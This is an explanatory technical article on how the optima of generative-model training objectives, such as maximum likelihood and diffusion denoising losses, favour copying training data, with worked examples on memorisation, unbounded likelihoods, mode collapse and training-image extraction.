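# How Training Objectives Shape What Generative Models Learn, and Whether That Matches Their Stated Purpose

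## Objectives, optima and stated purposes

A generative model produces new data by sampling from a probability distribution that it has learned from examples. Language models that write prose and code are generative models, as are image generators that turn captions into pictures. Developers train such a model by adjusting it to lower a number, called the training objective or loss, calculated from the model's outputs and the training data. They usually describe the model's purpose in quite different terms. For example, *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the main family of image generators, lists producing novel, realistic samples as one goal.

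A model's training loss can conflict with its makers' description of what it does. The makers of an image generator say it produces new pictures, but its loss is lowest when it reproduces only the pictures in its training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, conclude that any originality in such a model's pictures must come from its failure to meet its training objective. If that is right, neither the loss nor the description alone explains what the model does.

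### How a loss trains a model

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers for which $\theta$ is the usual symbol. For each setting of $\theta$, the model assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to every possible piece of data $x$ (or a probability density, if the data are continuous). The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the data someone actually has. For $n$ independent examples it is the product of $n$ probabilities, which is awkward to compute because the product is tiny. In practice people take logarithms, average them and flip the sign:

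$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i)$$

This average negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. With base-2 logarithms, it is the average number of bits needed to store an example losslessly using a compression scheme tuned to the model, as Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain for images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*.

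*Distribution approximation*, a university lecture (Malkin, 2026), describes a training loop that repeats three steps: drawing a small batch of examples, computing the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest), and moving $\theta$ a little in the opposite direction. Nothing in this loop checks whether the outputs are new, attractive, or true. Whatever the makers want has to come from the data, the formula for the loss, or the design of the network and its training.

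For a language model, $x$ is a text, split into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network gives a probability for each token given the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Raising the likelihood of a text therefore means predicting its tokens better. To generate text, the software samples a token, appends it and runs the network again.

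Other models generate in two stages. They first draw a latent variable, an unobserved random quantity $z$, from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. A network called the decoder then turns $z$ into a distribution over outputs, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$. Nothing in this set-up makes $z$ represent the pose and lighting in pictures of faces, though one might hope it would. Computing the likelihood of a picture requires summing or integrating over every $z$ that could have produced it, and *Generative Models* (2026) explains why this is infeasible for complex models. The variational autoencoder, a common latent-variable model, avoids this by using a second network, the encoder, to estimate which values of $z$ probably produced a given $x$. Training then raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood instead of the log-likelihood itself.

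Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. It may keep the cross-entropy objective and change the data, for instance to a few thousand exemplary answers to questions. It may instead change the objective to a reward, which is a score for each output, plus a penalty that keeps the model close to the reference model from which fine-tuning started. The best possible model then depends on the reward, the reference model and the size of the penalty, so it need not match the distribution of any data set.

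### Why the best likelihood goes to copying

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Now let $\hat p$ be the empirical distribution, which puts all its probability on the training examples, in proportion to how often each occurs. Putting $\hat p$ and the model into the formula and splitting the logarithm gives

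$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_x \hat p(x)\log \hat p(x) - \sum_x \hat p(x) \log p_\theta(x) = L(\theta) - H(\hat p)$$

where $H(\hat p)$ is the entropy of the training data. The entropy does not depend on $\theta$, so no amount of training changes it, and any drop in the loss is an equal drop in the divergence. Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising KL(data || model). It also follows that the loss cannot fall below $H(\hat p)$, and that it gets there only if the model's distribution is exactly $\hat p$.

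A tiny data set makes this concrete. Suppose the training data are A, A, B, C, and the model is unrestricted, so that it can be any distribution over four possible items A, B, C and D. The likelihood is $p_A^2\, p_B\, p_C$. It is greatest at $p_A = 1/2$, $p_B = 1/4$, $p_C = 1/4$, which are the observed frequencies. The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) prove that this is the unique optimum for any finite set of symbols. The loss there is

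$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

and D, which the data happen not to contain, gets probability zero. A more cautious model that set aside a fifth of its probability for D, and shrank the rest in proportion, would score about 1.82 bits. It does worse on the training data, always. But if the next item to arrive is a D, the cautious model's loss on it is 2.3 bits and the optimum's is infinite.

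The same holds in principle for digital pictures. Each pixel takes one of a finite number of values, so the set of possible pictures is finite, though enormous. The optimum therefore gives each of $n$ distinct training pictures probability $1/n$ and every other picture probability zero.

People use objectives with such an optimum because the problem goes away with enough data. If A, B, C and D all really occur, a long enough sample will contain all of them at about the right rates, and the empirical distribution will approach the distribution that produced the data. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, frames memorisation entirely in terms of the gap between these two distributions, since training uses the empirical one but aims to approximate the other. For pictures or long texts the gap never closes, because any data set leaves out nearly everything that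 could have been in it.

The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. For the same data and a model that only ever outputs A, KL(data || model) is infinite, because the model gives B and C zero probability, but KL(model || data) is just 1 bit. For a model that gives A, B, C and D a quarter each, KL(data || model) is half a bit, but KL(model || data) is infinite, because D is not in the data. So likelihood penalizes a model for missing things in the data, while the reverse divergence penalizes it for adding things that are not there. Some researchers prefer the reverse order for generating good-looking samples. But Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that with a finite data set, the reverse divergence forces the model to give zero probability to everything outside that set, which rules out new outputs. Likelihood leaves them possible,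 though this has a drawback.

### Purpose, objective, optimum, trained model

Discussions of what a generative model does often conflate four things: its stated purpose, its objective, the objective's optimum, and the trained model. For the image generator, the stated purpose is to make new and realistic pictures. The objective is a formula evaluated on the training pictures. The optimum is the distribution with the best possible value of that formula, whether or not training reaches it. If the objective is likelihood and the distribution is unrestricted, the optimum is the empirical distribution of the training pictures. The trained model is the network with the parameters it had when its developers stopped training.

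A model's purpose does not by itself determine its training objective. In *How to Train your Generative Models?*, Huszár argues that the objective should match how people will use the model, and says researchers often overlook this. He thinks likelihood is the wrong objective for a model whose samples will be shown to people, because a model trained on it that cannot fit the data perfectly tends to give probability to implausible outputs too. This objection does not apply to compressing files. Theis and colleagues list compression, denoising and filling in missing parts of an image among the uses of the same kind of model, and recommend testing each model on its intended use.

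"A note on the evaluation of generative models" also argues that a good log-likelihood doesn't guarantee good samples. Suppose an excellent image model is mixed with one that produces pure noise, so that 1% of samples come from the good model and 99% from the noise. The mixture still gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gave it, so its log-likelihood per image falls by at most $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). Differences between real models can run to thousands of nats, even for small 32-by-32 images. Nobody would train this mixture on purpose, but it shows that a model can have nearly the best loss and still produce noise 99% of the time.

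A trained model can also differ from the optimum because of limits built into the network. Suppose the network in the small example must give B, C and D equal probability. Its best available setting is then 1/2 for A and 1/6 for each of the others, with a loss of about 1.79 bits. The model now sometimes produces D, which is absent from its training data. Whether this is a sensible generalisation or a mistake depends on whether D occurs in the world, and the loss on A, A, B, C does not measure that.

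Real networks have similar but far subtler limitations, and training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions among those that fit the data. According to Pham, models trained by maximum likelihood generalise only because their form, their capacity and the way the optimiser works keep them away from the empirical distribution. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about image models trained by denoising. This has to be true as far as it goes, because a model that gives any probability to an unseen picture is by definition not at the optimum. But a model can miss the optimum in endless ways, including the mixture with noise, so missing it explains why the outputs are not all copies but not why so many of them are good pictures.

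### Three senses of "represents"

People also ask what a generative model represents, and "represents" has at least three senses. For example, a language model could be trained on one town's daily weather logs, each a long string of the words "wet" and "dry".

In one sense, the model represents the town's weather if wet spells are as frequent and as long in the strings it generates as in the real logs. This is a claim about the distribution the model samples from, and one can check it without examining the model's internals.

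In another sense, the claim is about internal representations, which are patterns of activity inside the model that carry information and help produce its output. For example, the activity after the model has processed thirty days of a log might reveal whether it is winter, even though no log mentions the seasons. Activity carries information about anything it is statistically related to. Activity related to winter is also related to short days and high heating bills, so it carries information about all three.

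The remaining sense concerns what a state is about. The pattern might be about winter, about short days, or only about which word comes next. If it is about winter, it can be wrong, for instance when a rainy July triggers it, whereas a correlation can only be weaker or stronger. Philosophers' theories of content disagree over what determines which of these the pattern is about.

The loss constrains these three to very different degrees. Cross-entropy depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it constrains the internal states only as far as they affect those probabilities. The variational autoencoder's objective contains a term for the latent variable, but that term just pulls the encoder's estimates towards the simple distribution from which $z$ is drawn, without specifying that $z$ should represent pose, lighting or winter.

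### Memorisation and mode collapse

Memorisation is a fault in which a model stores training examples in a way that lets it reproduce them exactly or almost exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) loosely describes it as a model assigning unusually high probability to specific training sequences. The paper adds that researchers mostly study memorisation through outputs, because they typically cannot find where in the network a given item is stored.

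Unusually high compared with what? van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, compare the model with one trained in the same way on the same data minus the example in question. Their score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$M(x) = \log P(x \mid \text{data}) - \log P(x \mid \text{data without } x)$$

For the data set A, A, B, C, the unrestricted optimum gives C probability 1/4. If C were left out, that probability would be zero, so the score for C is infinite. Leaving out one of the two As only lowers A's probability from 1/2 to 1/3, which gives a score of about 0.4 nats. A is generated more often than C, but its probability depends far less on any single copy.

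With real networks, the scores are finite but can still be large. When van den Burg and Williams trained a variational autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, one image had a log-probability of about −178 when left out of training and about −97 when included. The second figure is about average for images of that digit. This happened at a learning rate that did not produce the usual sign of overfitting, a gap between training and test loss. So a model can memorise in one region of its data while generalising well elsewhere, and an overall test score may not show it.

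Mode collapse means producing only a few kinds of output where many would be valid. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with cat pictures. The data contain both orange tabbies and calicos, but the collapsed model produces far too many tabbies. Those tabbies may all be realistic and new. A model that copies random pictures from its training set has perfect realism and variety but produces nothing new. Alaa and colleagues therefore measure realism, variety and novelty separately. Mode collapse and copying can also occur together, as in a model that returns the same training picture every time.

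Cross-entropy on the training data favors a model that copies the data over one that leaves part of it out. If the data are A, A, B, C, a model that produces A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each has a loss of 1.5 bits per example, the lowest possible. A model that never produces C has an infinite loss.

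## When the best score goes to copying one example

Cross-entropy discourages a model from repeating one example, because the loss is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to any other example in the training set. This protection fails if the training set has only one example, the model assigns densities (which have no upper limit), or the objective scores the model's own samples under a fixed distribution.

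### A training set of one

Suppose the training set contains only one item, A. The empirical distribution then puts all its probability on A, so an unrestricted model reaches the minimum loss of zero only by always producing A.

Even when the dataset is large, a model that responds to an input often has only one training example for a given input. A captioned image generator learns a distribution over pictures for each caption. If a caption occurs only once in the data, the loss for that caption is lowest when the model returns exactly the picture paired with it. Similarly, most fifty-word passages occur only once in a language model's training text, so exactly one token follows each of them. The loss is lowest when the model gives that token probability 1, even where a writer could have continued in many ways.

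The main obstacle to copying one example is that a network uses the same parameters to compute the probabilities for every caption or passage, so raising the probability of one continuation also changes the predictions for similar passages that continue differently. This obstacle comes from the network rather than the objective, and it weakens as networks grow and as the same text appears more often in the data.

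### Densities have no upper limit

A probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. The density of a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$ at its centre, which is about 0.4 when $s = 1$ and about 40 when $s = 0.01$. The curve gets taller as it gets narrower, and the area under it stays at 1.

Take three data points, 0, 1 and 2. The best single Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 2/3, and its log-likelihood is about −3.65. Now let the model be an equal mixture of two Gaussians, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the other with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$:

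$$p(x) = \tfrac12\, \mathcal N(x; 1, 1) + \tfrac12\, \mathcal N(x; 0, s^2)$$

| $s$ | log density at 0 | at 1 | at 2 | log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −1.61 | −2.11 | −2.97 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | −1.61 | −2.11 | −0.73 |
| 0.000001 | 12.20 | −1.61 | −2.11 | 8.48 |

Each tenfold narrowing adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to the score. This can continue indefinitely, so the score has no maximum. At the bottom of the table, half of the model's samples lie within a few millionths of 0. The model has not become better at predicting new data. A fourth observation at 0.5 would have a log density of −1.74 however small $s$ gets, compared with −0.90 under the best single Gaussian.

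This requires the wide component. A single Gaussian with mean 0 and $s = 0.01$ would give the points 1 and 2 log densities of about −5,000 and −20,000. In the mixture, the wide component keeps the log densities of those points above a fixed level, while the log density at 0 grows without limit as $s$ shrinks.

However, a model with three narrow components, one on each point, raises its score faster than a model that copies one point. It gains 6.9 for each tenfold narrowing and already scores about 7.8 at $s = 0.01$. Unlimited density favours concentrating on the data, but it leads to copying a single example only when the model cannot put a spike on every example, or when training happens to find one spike first.

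*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) traces the problem to work by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and by Day in 1969. It also cites a 2003 result by Biernacki and Chrétien that once the parameters are close to a degenerate solution, the EM algorithm, the usual method for fitting mixtures, moves towards it and diverges extremely fast. So ordinary fitting procedures can run into these spikes.

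### A decoder that stores one picture

Latent-variable models are also mixtures, with one component for every value of the latent variable $z$. Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, asked whether their likelihood has an upper limit when the decoder outputs a Gaussian with a mean $\mu(z)$ and a covariance $\Sigma(z)$, both computed by a neural network. They proved that it has none, by writing down a sequence of decoders, numbered $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, that sends it to infinity:

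$$\mu_k(z) = x_i, \qquad \Sigma_k(z) = \exp\!\big(\alpha_k \tanh(\alpha_k w^\top z) - \alpha_k\big)\, I$$

Here $x_i$ is one training picture, $w$ is any nonzero vector, $\alpha_k$ grows without limit along the sequence, and $I$ is the identity matrix, so every pixel has the same variance. The mean does not depend on the latent variable $z$. The variance depends on $z$ through the sign of $w^\top z$, which divides the latent space into two halves. Because tanh runs from −1 to 1, the exponent approaches $-2\alpha_k$ where $w^\top z$ is negative, and the variance goes to zero. Where $w^\top z$ is positive, the exponent approaches 0 and the variance goes to 1. With $\alpha_k = 10$, for example, the variance is about two billionths at $w^\top z = -1$ and almost exactly 1 at $w^\top z = 1$.

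This is nearly the two-Gaussian mixture again, except that both components now have the same centre. The proof that the likelihood diverges has two steps:

- For the stored picture $x_i$, the half of the latent space with vanishing variance $v$ contributes a density proportional to $(2\pi v)^{-d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This goes to infinity as $v$ goes to zero.
- For any other training picture $x_j$, the half with variance near 1 contributes a density roughly proportional to $(2\pi)^{-d/2}\exp(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2/2)$. This may be tiny, but it does not shrink as $\alpha_k$ grows.

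One term of the log-likelihood therefore rises without limit while the rest stay above a fixed value. The effect is much stronger with many pixels than in one dimension. With 1,000 pixel values, each tenfold narrowing adds about 2,300 nats. A decoder with one hidden unit is enough, with the picture $x_i$ stored in the bias of its output layer.

Mattei and Frellsen state in Proposition 1 that such a model's density depends only on the distance from $x_i$ and falls as that distance grows. So every sample it generates is $x_i$ plus either almost no noise or a lot. They link this to mode collapse, since the model's only peak is at one training picture. The construction works equally well for every training picture and every $w$, so the likelihood doesn't favor one stored picture over another.

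Training may not find a sequence that exists on paper. To check, Mattei and Frellsen trained two variational autoencoders on the Frey faces, which are frames from a video of one man's face. When the variance was unconstrained, the training objective appeared to diverge, and performance on new data kept getting worse. The blow-up therefore happens in practice, but the experiment tracks likelihoods and does not establish that the network settled on a single face, since it could have got a very high score in other ways.

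Repeating one example is only one of many ways a model can reach unlimited likelihood. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, consider data that fill only a thin part of the space of possible pictures, as a curve fills no area on a page. Suppose every picture in a collection has a perfectly black border. A model can then narrow its density around black for the border pixels and gain likelihood without limit, whatever it does with the rest of the picture. Its likelihood also rises on new pictures, since they have black borders too, so in this case a test set does not reveal the fault. They describe a general theorem that the likelihood can diverge while the model approaches any distribution on the thin set, including wrong ones.

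### Floors, noise and rounding

The simplest remedy is to forbid very small variances. Mattei and Frellsen's Proposition 2 says that if no variance in the decoder's output, in any direction, can fall below some $\xi > 0$, then the log-likelihood of $n$ pictures is at most

$$-n\,d \log\sqrt{2\pi\xi}$$

If the variances cannot fall below $\xi$, no Gaussian in the mixture can have a density above $(2\pi\xi)^{-d/2}$, and their average cannot exceed that bound either. A developer can impose this floor by adding a constant to the variances that the decoder computes.

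A bad model can still score best when the likelihood is bounded. In the example with the points 0, 1 and 2, a floor of 0.1 on $s$ limits the mixture's log-likelihood to −2.97, which is still higher than the −3.65 of the best single Gaussian. The spike on 0 loses its advantage only if the floor is above about 0.21. Mattei and Frellsen also prove that, with a floor in place, a mixture of at most $n$ Gaussians achieves the highest possible likelihood, and that a flexible enough decoder can get arbitrarily close to that likelihood. If the floor is small compared with the distances between training pictures, this mixture has one narrow component on each picture, which makes it a slightly blurred copy of the training set.

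Developers of audio models have used such floors for years. In *ClariNet*, Ping, Peng and Chen (2018) built a speech generator that predicts each point of a sound wave as a Gaussian. When the predictions became very accurate, the standard deviation could shrink and make the likelihood numerically unstable, so they kept its logarithm from going below −9. That is a standard deviation of about 0.00012, or four of the steps into which 16-bit audio divides the range from −1 to 1. They first used −7, but −9 gave better results on various data sets, though training took longer.

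Adding fresh random noise to the data at every training step also limits the likelihood, because even a perfect model cannot predict the noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $t$, the average log-likelihood per pixel value cannot exceed $-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,t^2)$, which is about 3.2 nats for $t = 0.01$ and 1.6 nats for $t = 0.05$. This limit matters for normalising flows, which turn simple noise into data through an invertible function and so can compute their likelihood exactly. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training such a model on images becomes unstable when the noise is too small, and attributes this to the unbounded likelihood. The team set the minimum noise level at 0.01.

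The amount of noise that gives the best pictures can be larger than the amount needed to keep training stable. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (2024) reports the best sample quality with noise of standard deviation about 0.05, for pixel values between −1 and 1. Earlier flows used just enough noise to smooth out the rounding of pixel values, a standard deviation of only 0.002. More noise also has a drawback, since the model learns to generate noisy pictures that then have to be cleaned. Chen and colleagues found that a little noise gave rich textures but poor overall structure, while a lot of noise gave good structure but blurry pictures. They therefore trained one model at many noise levels and removed the noise in several steps.

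Limiting the density also limits what the model can learn. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that any sequence of ordinary densities that converges to a distribution on a thin set must become arbitrarily large on or near that set. If real pictures lie on such a set, no penalty or network design can give both stable likelihoods and an exact fit. A floor keeps the likelihoods stable, but the model then learns a slightly thickened version of the data.

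The problem does not arise with binary data. If each pixel is either black or white, the model assigns every picture a probability rather than a density, and a probability is at most 1, so the log-likelihood can never be positive (Mattei and Frellsen's Proposition 3). The argument covers anything made of discrete symbols, including text, so the likelihood of a language model is bounded too. It might also explain why, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note, variational autoencoders that treat pixels as discrete do better than those that treat them as continuous.

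Liu, Wu and Meeker (2015), in *Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded “Likelihood” Problem*, trace the unbounded likelihood to the use of a density at a point to approximate the probability of an interval. All real measurements are rounded, so an observation recorded as 0 stands for a range of values near 0, and the correct likelihood uses the probability of that range. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 are rounded to whole numbers. Once the narrow Gaussian fits between −0.5 and 0.5, it gives that interval a probability of about 1, and narrowing it further gains almost nothing. The mixture's log-likelihood levels off at about −4.24, which is worse than the −3.64 reached by a single Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.76. Rounding will not always be coarse enough for the single Gaussian to score higher, but it always makes the mixture's score finite.

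Researchers still run into ill-posed likelihoods in new settings. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, study networks that predict a mean and a noise level for each input. If the network fits even one training value exactly, it can keep shrinking the predicted noise there, and the loss falls without limit. They prove that penalising only the mean or only the noise level leaves the loss unbounded, so both need a penalty. In classical statistics, *Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026) describes two remedies for mixtures, a penalty on small variances or one variance shared by all components.

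Sharing one variance prevents the blow-up for two Gaussians on three points, because a spike on one point would make the other component too narrow to cover the remaining two. Dai and Wipf proved in 2019 that this protection does not extend to a flexible variational autoencoder. On thin data, its shared variance can go to zero while its reconstructions of the training pictures become perfect. *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning* (2026) cites the blow-up as a reason to replace learned variances with fixed ones in a visual-reasoning system. However, it fixes the variances of the latent code, so the bound in Proposition 2, which concerns the decoder's output, does not apply to them.

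### Scoring samples under a fixed distribution

In ordinary training the examples come from the data and the model scores them. Some methods reverse the roles: the model $q$ produces the outputs, and a fixed distribution $p$ scores them. The cost is then

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

This is an average of $-\log p(x)$ over the model's outputs, and no average can be lower than its smallest term, so a model does best by always giving the most likely output. If $p$ gives three outputs probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, a model that always gives the first one has a loss of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.916$ nats. A model that samples from $p$ itself matches the scoring distribution perfectly but has a loss of 1.081 nats. Unlike the spikes on continuous data, this collapse doesn't require infinite density and happens just as readily with discrete outputs.

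Subtracting the entropy of the model's outputs, $H(q) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$, removes the incentive:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) - H(q) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The right-hand side is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise, so $p is the optimum again. The model that always gives the first output has no entropy and still has a loss of 0.916, while the one that samples from $p$ now has a loss of zero. If the entropy term has weight $\lambda$, the optimum is proportional to $p(x)^{1/\lambda}$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the three outputs get probabilities of 46%, 36% and 18%, and at $\lambda = 0.1$, the first output alone gets 79%.

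van den Oord, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel WaveNet*, used this objective for speech. They had an accurate but slow model, WaveNet, that generated sound one point at a time, and they wanted a fast one that generated all the points at once. The fast model produced audio, and the slow model, which no longer changed, scored it. Without the entropy term, they say, the optimal audio is almost completely silent, even when the model has text to read out.

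In white noise, every point is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0. The likeliest recording is 0 at every point, which is silence, although real white noise is a constant hiss. For one second of sound at 24,000 points, silence has a log density about 12,000 nats higher than a typical recording. So the single target of an objective that rewards only high density need not resemble any training example. The target also depends on how the data is represented. A nonlinear change to the audio signal moves the point of highest density but leaves the KL divergence the same.

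The entropy term corrected the optimum, but it was not enough to train a good model. Van den Oord and colleagues found that the KL divergence alone still did not give natural speech, and that low-volume audio could satisfy it. Ping and colleagues trained a fast model in a similar way and got whispering voices. Both teams added a loss that compares the strength of different frequencies in generated audio and real recordings. Listeners gave the fast WaveNet trained with this and two further losses the same average rating as the slow one, 4.41 out of 5.

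The same kind of collapse affects systems that turn text into three-dimensional objects. Many of them adjust an object until pictures of it, taken from random angles, score well under a fixed image model. The results often have a face on every side. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) show why in *Taming Mode Collapse in Score Distillation for Text-to-3D Generation*. The usual objective is a KL divergence, which includes an entropy term, but it measures entropy separately for each camera angle. An object yields only one picture from a given angle, plus noise of a fixed size, so this entropy is constant. Training therefore only raises the likelihood of each view, and image models assign the highest likelihood to front views. Wang and colleagues added a term for the entropy of the pictures across all angles, which depends on the object's shape, and repeated faces became less common.

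For text, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) analyses a model whose reward is the log-likelihood that its earlier version assigns to each response. The optimum is again to always give the most likely response to each prompt. This is one reason reward-based fine-tuning normally includes a penalty with an entropy term.

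## Why image models trained by denoising do not simply copy

Diffusion models, the main family of image generators, make pictures by removing noise a little at a time. Their loss is a squared error, which cannot fall below zero, whereas densities can rise without limit. The loss's optimum has an exact formula, and a model at that optimum generates only its training pictures. Trained models occasionally reproduce training pictures, but they mostly produce new ones. Researchers attribute the new pictures to networks too small to store the data, to training that ends before copying starts, and to the way the networks process images.

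### Training and generation

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a training picture $x_i$, a noise level $\sigma$ and some Gaussian noise $z$.
2. Add them to get a noisy picture, $x = x_i + \sigma z$.
3. Give the network $x$ and $\sigma$, and take its output $m_\theta(x, \sigma)$ as a guess at the clean picture.
4. Adjust the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared distance between the guess and $x_i$.

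The loss is the average of that squared distance over pictures, noise levels and noise:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m_\theta(x_i + \sigma z,\, \sigma) - x_i \rVert^2$$

*Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses this version with noise levels from 0.002, which is invisible, to 80, which hides the picture completely. Many systems predict the noise instead of the picture. Subtracting the noise from $x$ gives the picture, so the two approaches differ only in how much weight they give each noise level.

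To generate, the software starts from pure noise at the highest level, asks the network for its guess $m$, and moves part of the way towards it. It then repeats this at a lower noise level. In the simplest version, a step from $\sigma$ down to $\sigma'$ replaces $x$ by

$$x' = m + \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}(x - m)$$

so halving the noise level halves the distance to the current guess. The last step, to $\sigma' = 0$, lands exactly on the guess.

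### The best possible denoiser

A noisy picture $x$ could have come from many clean ones. If the clean picture $x_i$ has probability $w_i$ given $x$, the expected squared error of a guess $m$ is $\sum_i w_i \lVert m - x_i\rVert^2$. Its derivative with respect to $m$ is $2(m - \sum_i w_i x_i)$, so the best guess is the average of the clean pictures, weighted by their probabilities.

With a finite training set, the only candidates are the training pictures. Each is equally likely in advance, and Gaussian noise turns $x_i$ into $x$ with a density proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$. Bayes' rule then gives the optimal denoiser:

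$$m(x,\sigma) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x - x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)}$$

When the noise is strong, all the weights are similar, so the guess is a blurry average of the whole training set. When the noise is weak, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training picture.

Take two "pictures" with a single pixel each, one with value −1 and the other +1. The squared terms cancel and the formula reduces to

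$$m(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{x/\sigma^2} - e^{-x/\sigma^2}}{e^{x/\sigma^2} + e^{-x/\sigma^2}} = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

For $x = 0.3$ this is 0.29 at $\sigma = 1$, a cautious guess that leans slightly towards +1. At $\sigma = 0.2$ it is almost exactly 1. Generation from $x = 0.3$ in three coarse steps goes like this:

| Noise level | $x$ | Optimal guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| 0.5 | 0.296 | 0.828 |
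| 0.2 | 0.615 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1.000 | |

With finer steps, every positive starting point still ends at +1 and every negative one at −1. Half of the samples copy one training point and half copy the other, which is exactly the empirical distribution.

The same thing happens with real pictures. Kamb and Ganguli describe it as a feedback loop in which a training picture gets more weight, and pulls the sample harder, as the sample gets closer to it.

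### Copies extracted from real systems

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed that diffusion models can reproduce their training pictures, so replacing real pictures with synthetic ones is not a safe way to protect privacy, as some researchers had hoped it would be. The main target was Stable Diffusion, an openly available model with 890 million parameters, trained on 160 million captioned pictures. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training pictures and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. Different random noise normally gives different pictures, so they suspected a copy when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. From Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, they recovered near-identical copies of over a hundred training pictures, including photographs of named people and company logos.

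They also trained hundreds of models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training pictures. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that they recovered 1,280 training pictures from these models, but that the attack required several models trained on different subsets and a training set the attacker could search.

A hundred copies from so many attempts is few, but Nasr and colleagues chose duplicated pictures because these are far more likely to be reproduced, so their count is little guide to how often ordinary prompts produce copies. Duplication matters partly because the optimal denoiser gives a picture that occurs $k$ times in the training set $k$ times the weight. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that extraction from Stable Diffusion succeeds more often when there are more duplicates, and that removing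 duplicates reduces it.

Removing duplicates from the training data did not eliminate copying. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) found outputs that kept a training picture largely intact but changed parts of it, which makes them harder to detect. Newer systems still produced such partial copies, even some trained on deduplicated data.

### Networks too small to store the data

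The optimal denoiser contains every training picture, so a network too small to store them all cannot match it. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, turned this idea into a prediction. They generated data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, so they knew the true distribution, and used denoisers whose capacity they could set exactly. They then compared the training losses of two hypothetical denoisers: one that stores as many training examples as its capacity allows and ignores the rest, and the ideal denoiser for the true distribution, which stores none.

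A small storing denoiser does very well on the few training examples it holds but badly on the rest, so its loss is higher than the ideal denoiser's. As its capacity grows, it stores more of the data, and at some size its loss drops below the ideal denoiser's. Buchanan and colleagues hypothesised that trained networks switch from generating new outputs to copying at that size, and their experiments on synthetic data closely matched the predicted size. A network can therefore start copying before it is big enough to store the whole training set.

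Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because even networks easily large enough to copy their training pictures train for a long time before they start copying. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, trained networks of about 500 million parameters on sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures. By the end of training, all of them copied to some extent, from 1% of outputs with the largest training set to 100% with the smaller ones. But when training on the 16,384 pictures stopped earlier, the network produced no copies and its pictures were better.

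### Training that stops before copying starts

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when copying begins. They trained a network with four million parameters on small greyscale photographs of celebrities' faces, using training sets of various sizes. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Picture quality peaked after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started later with larger sets, at roughly 300 steps per training picture, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces. With 32,768 faces, the losses on training pictures and new pictures were still close after 11 million steps.

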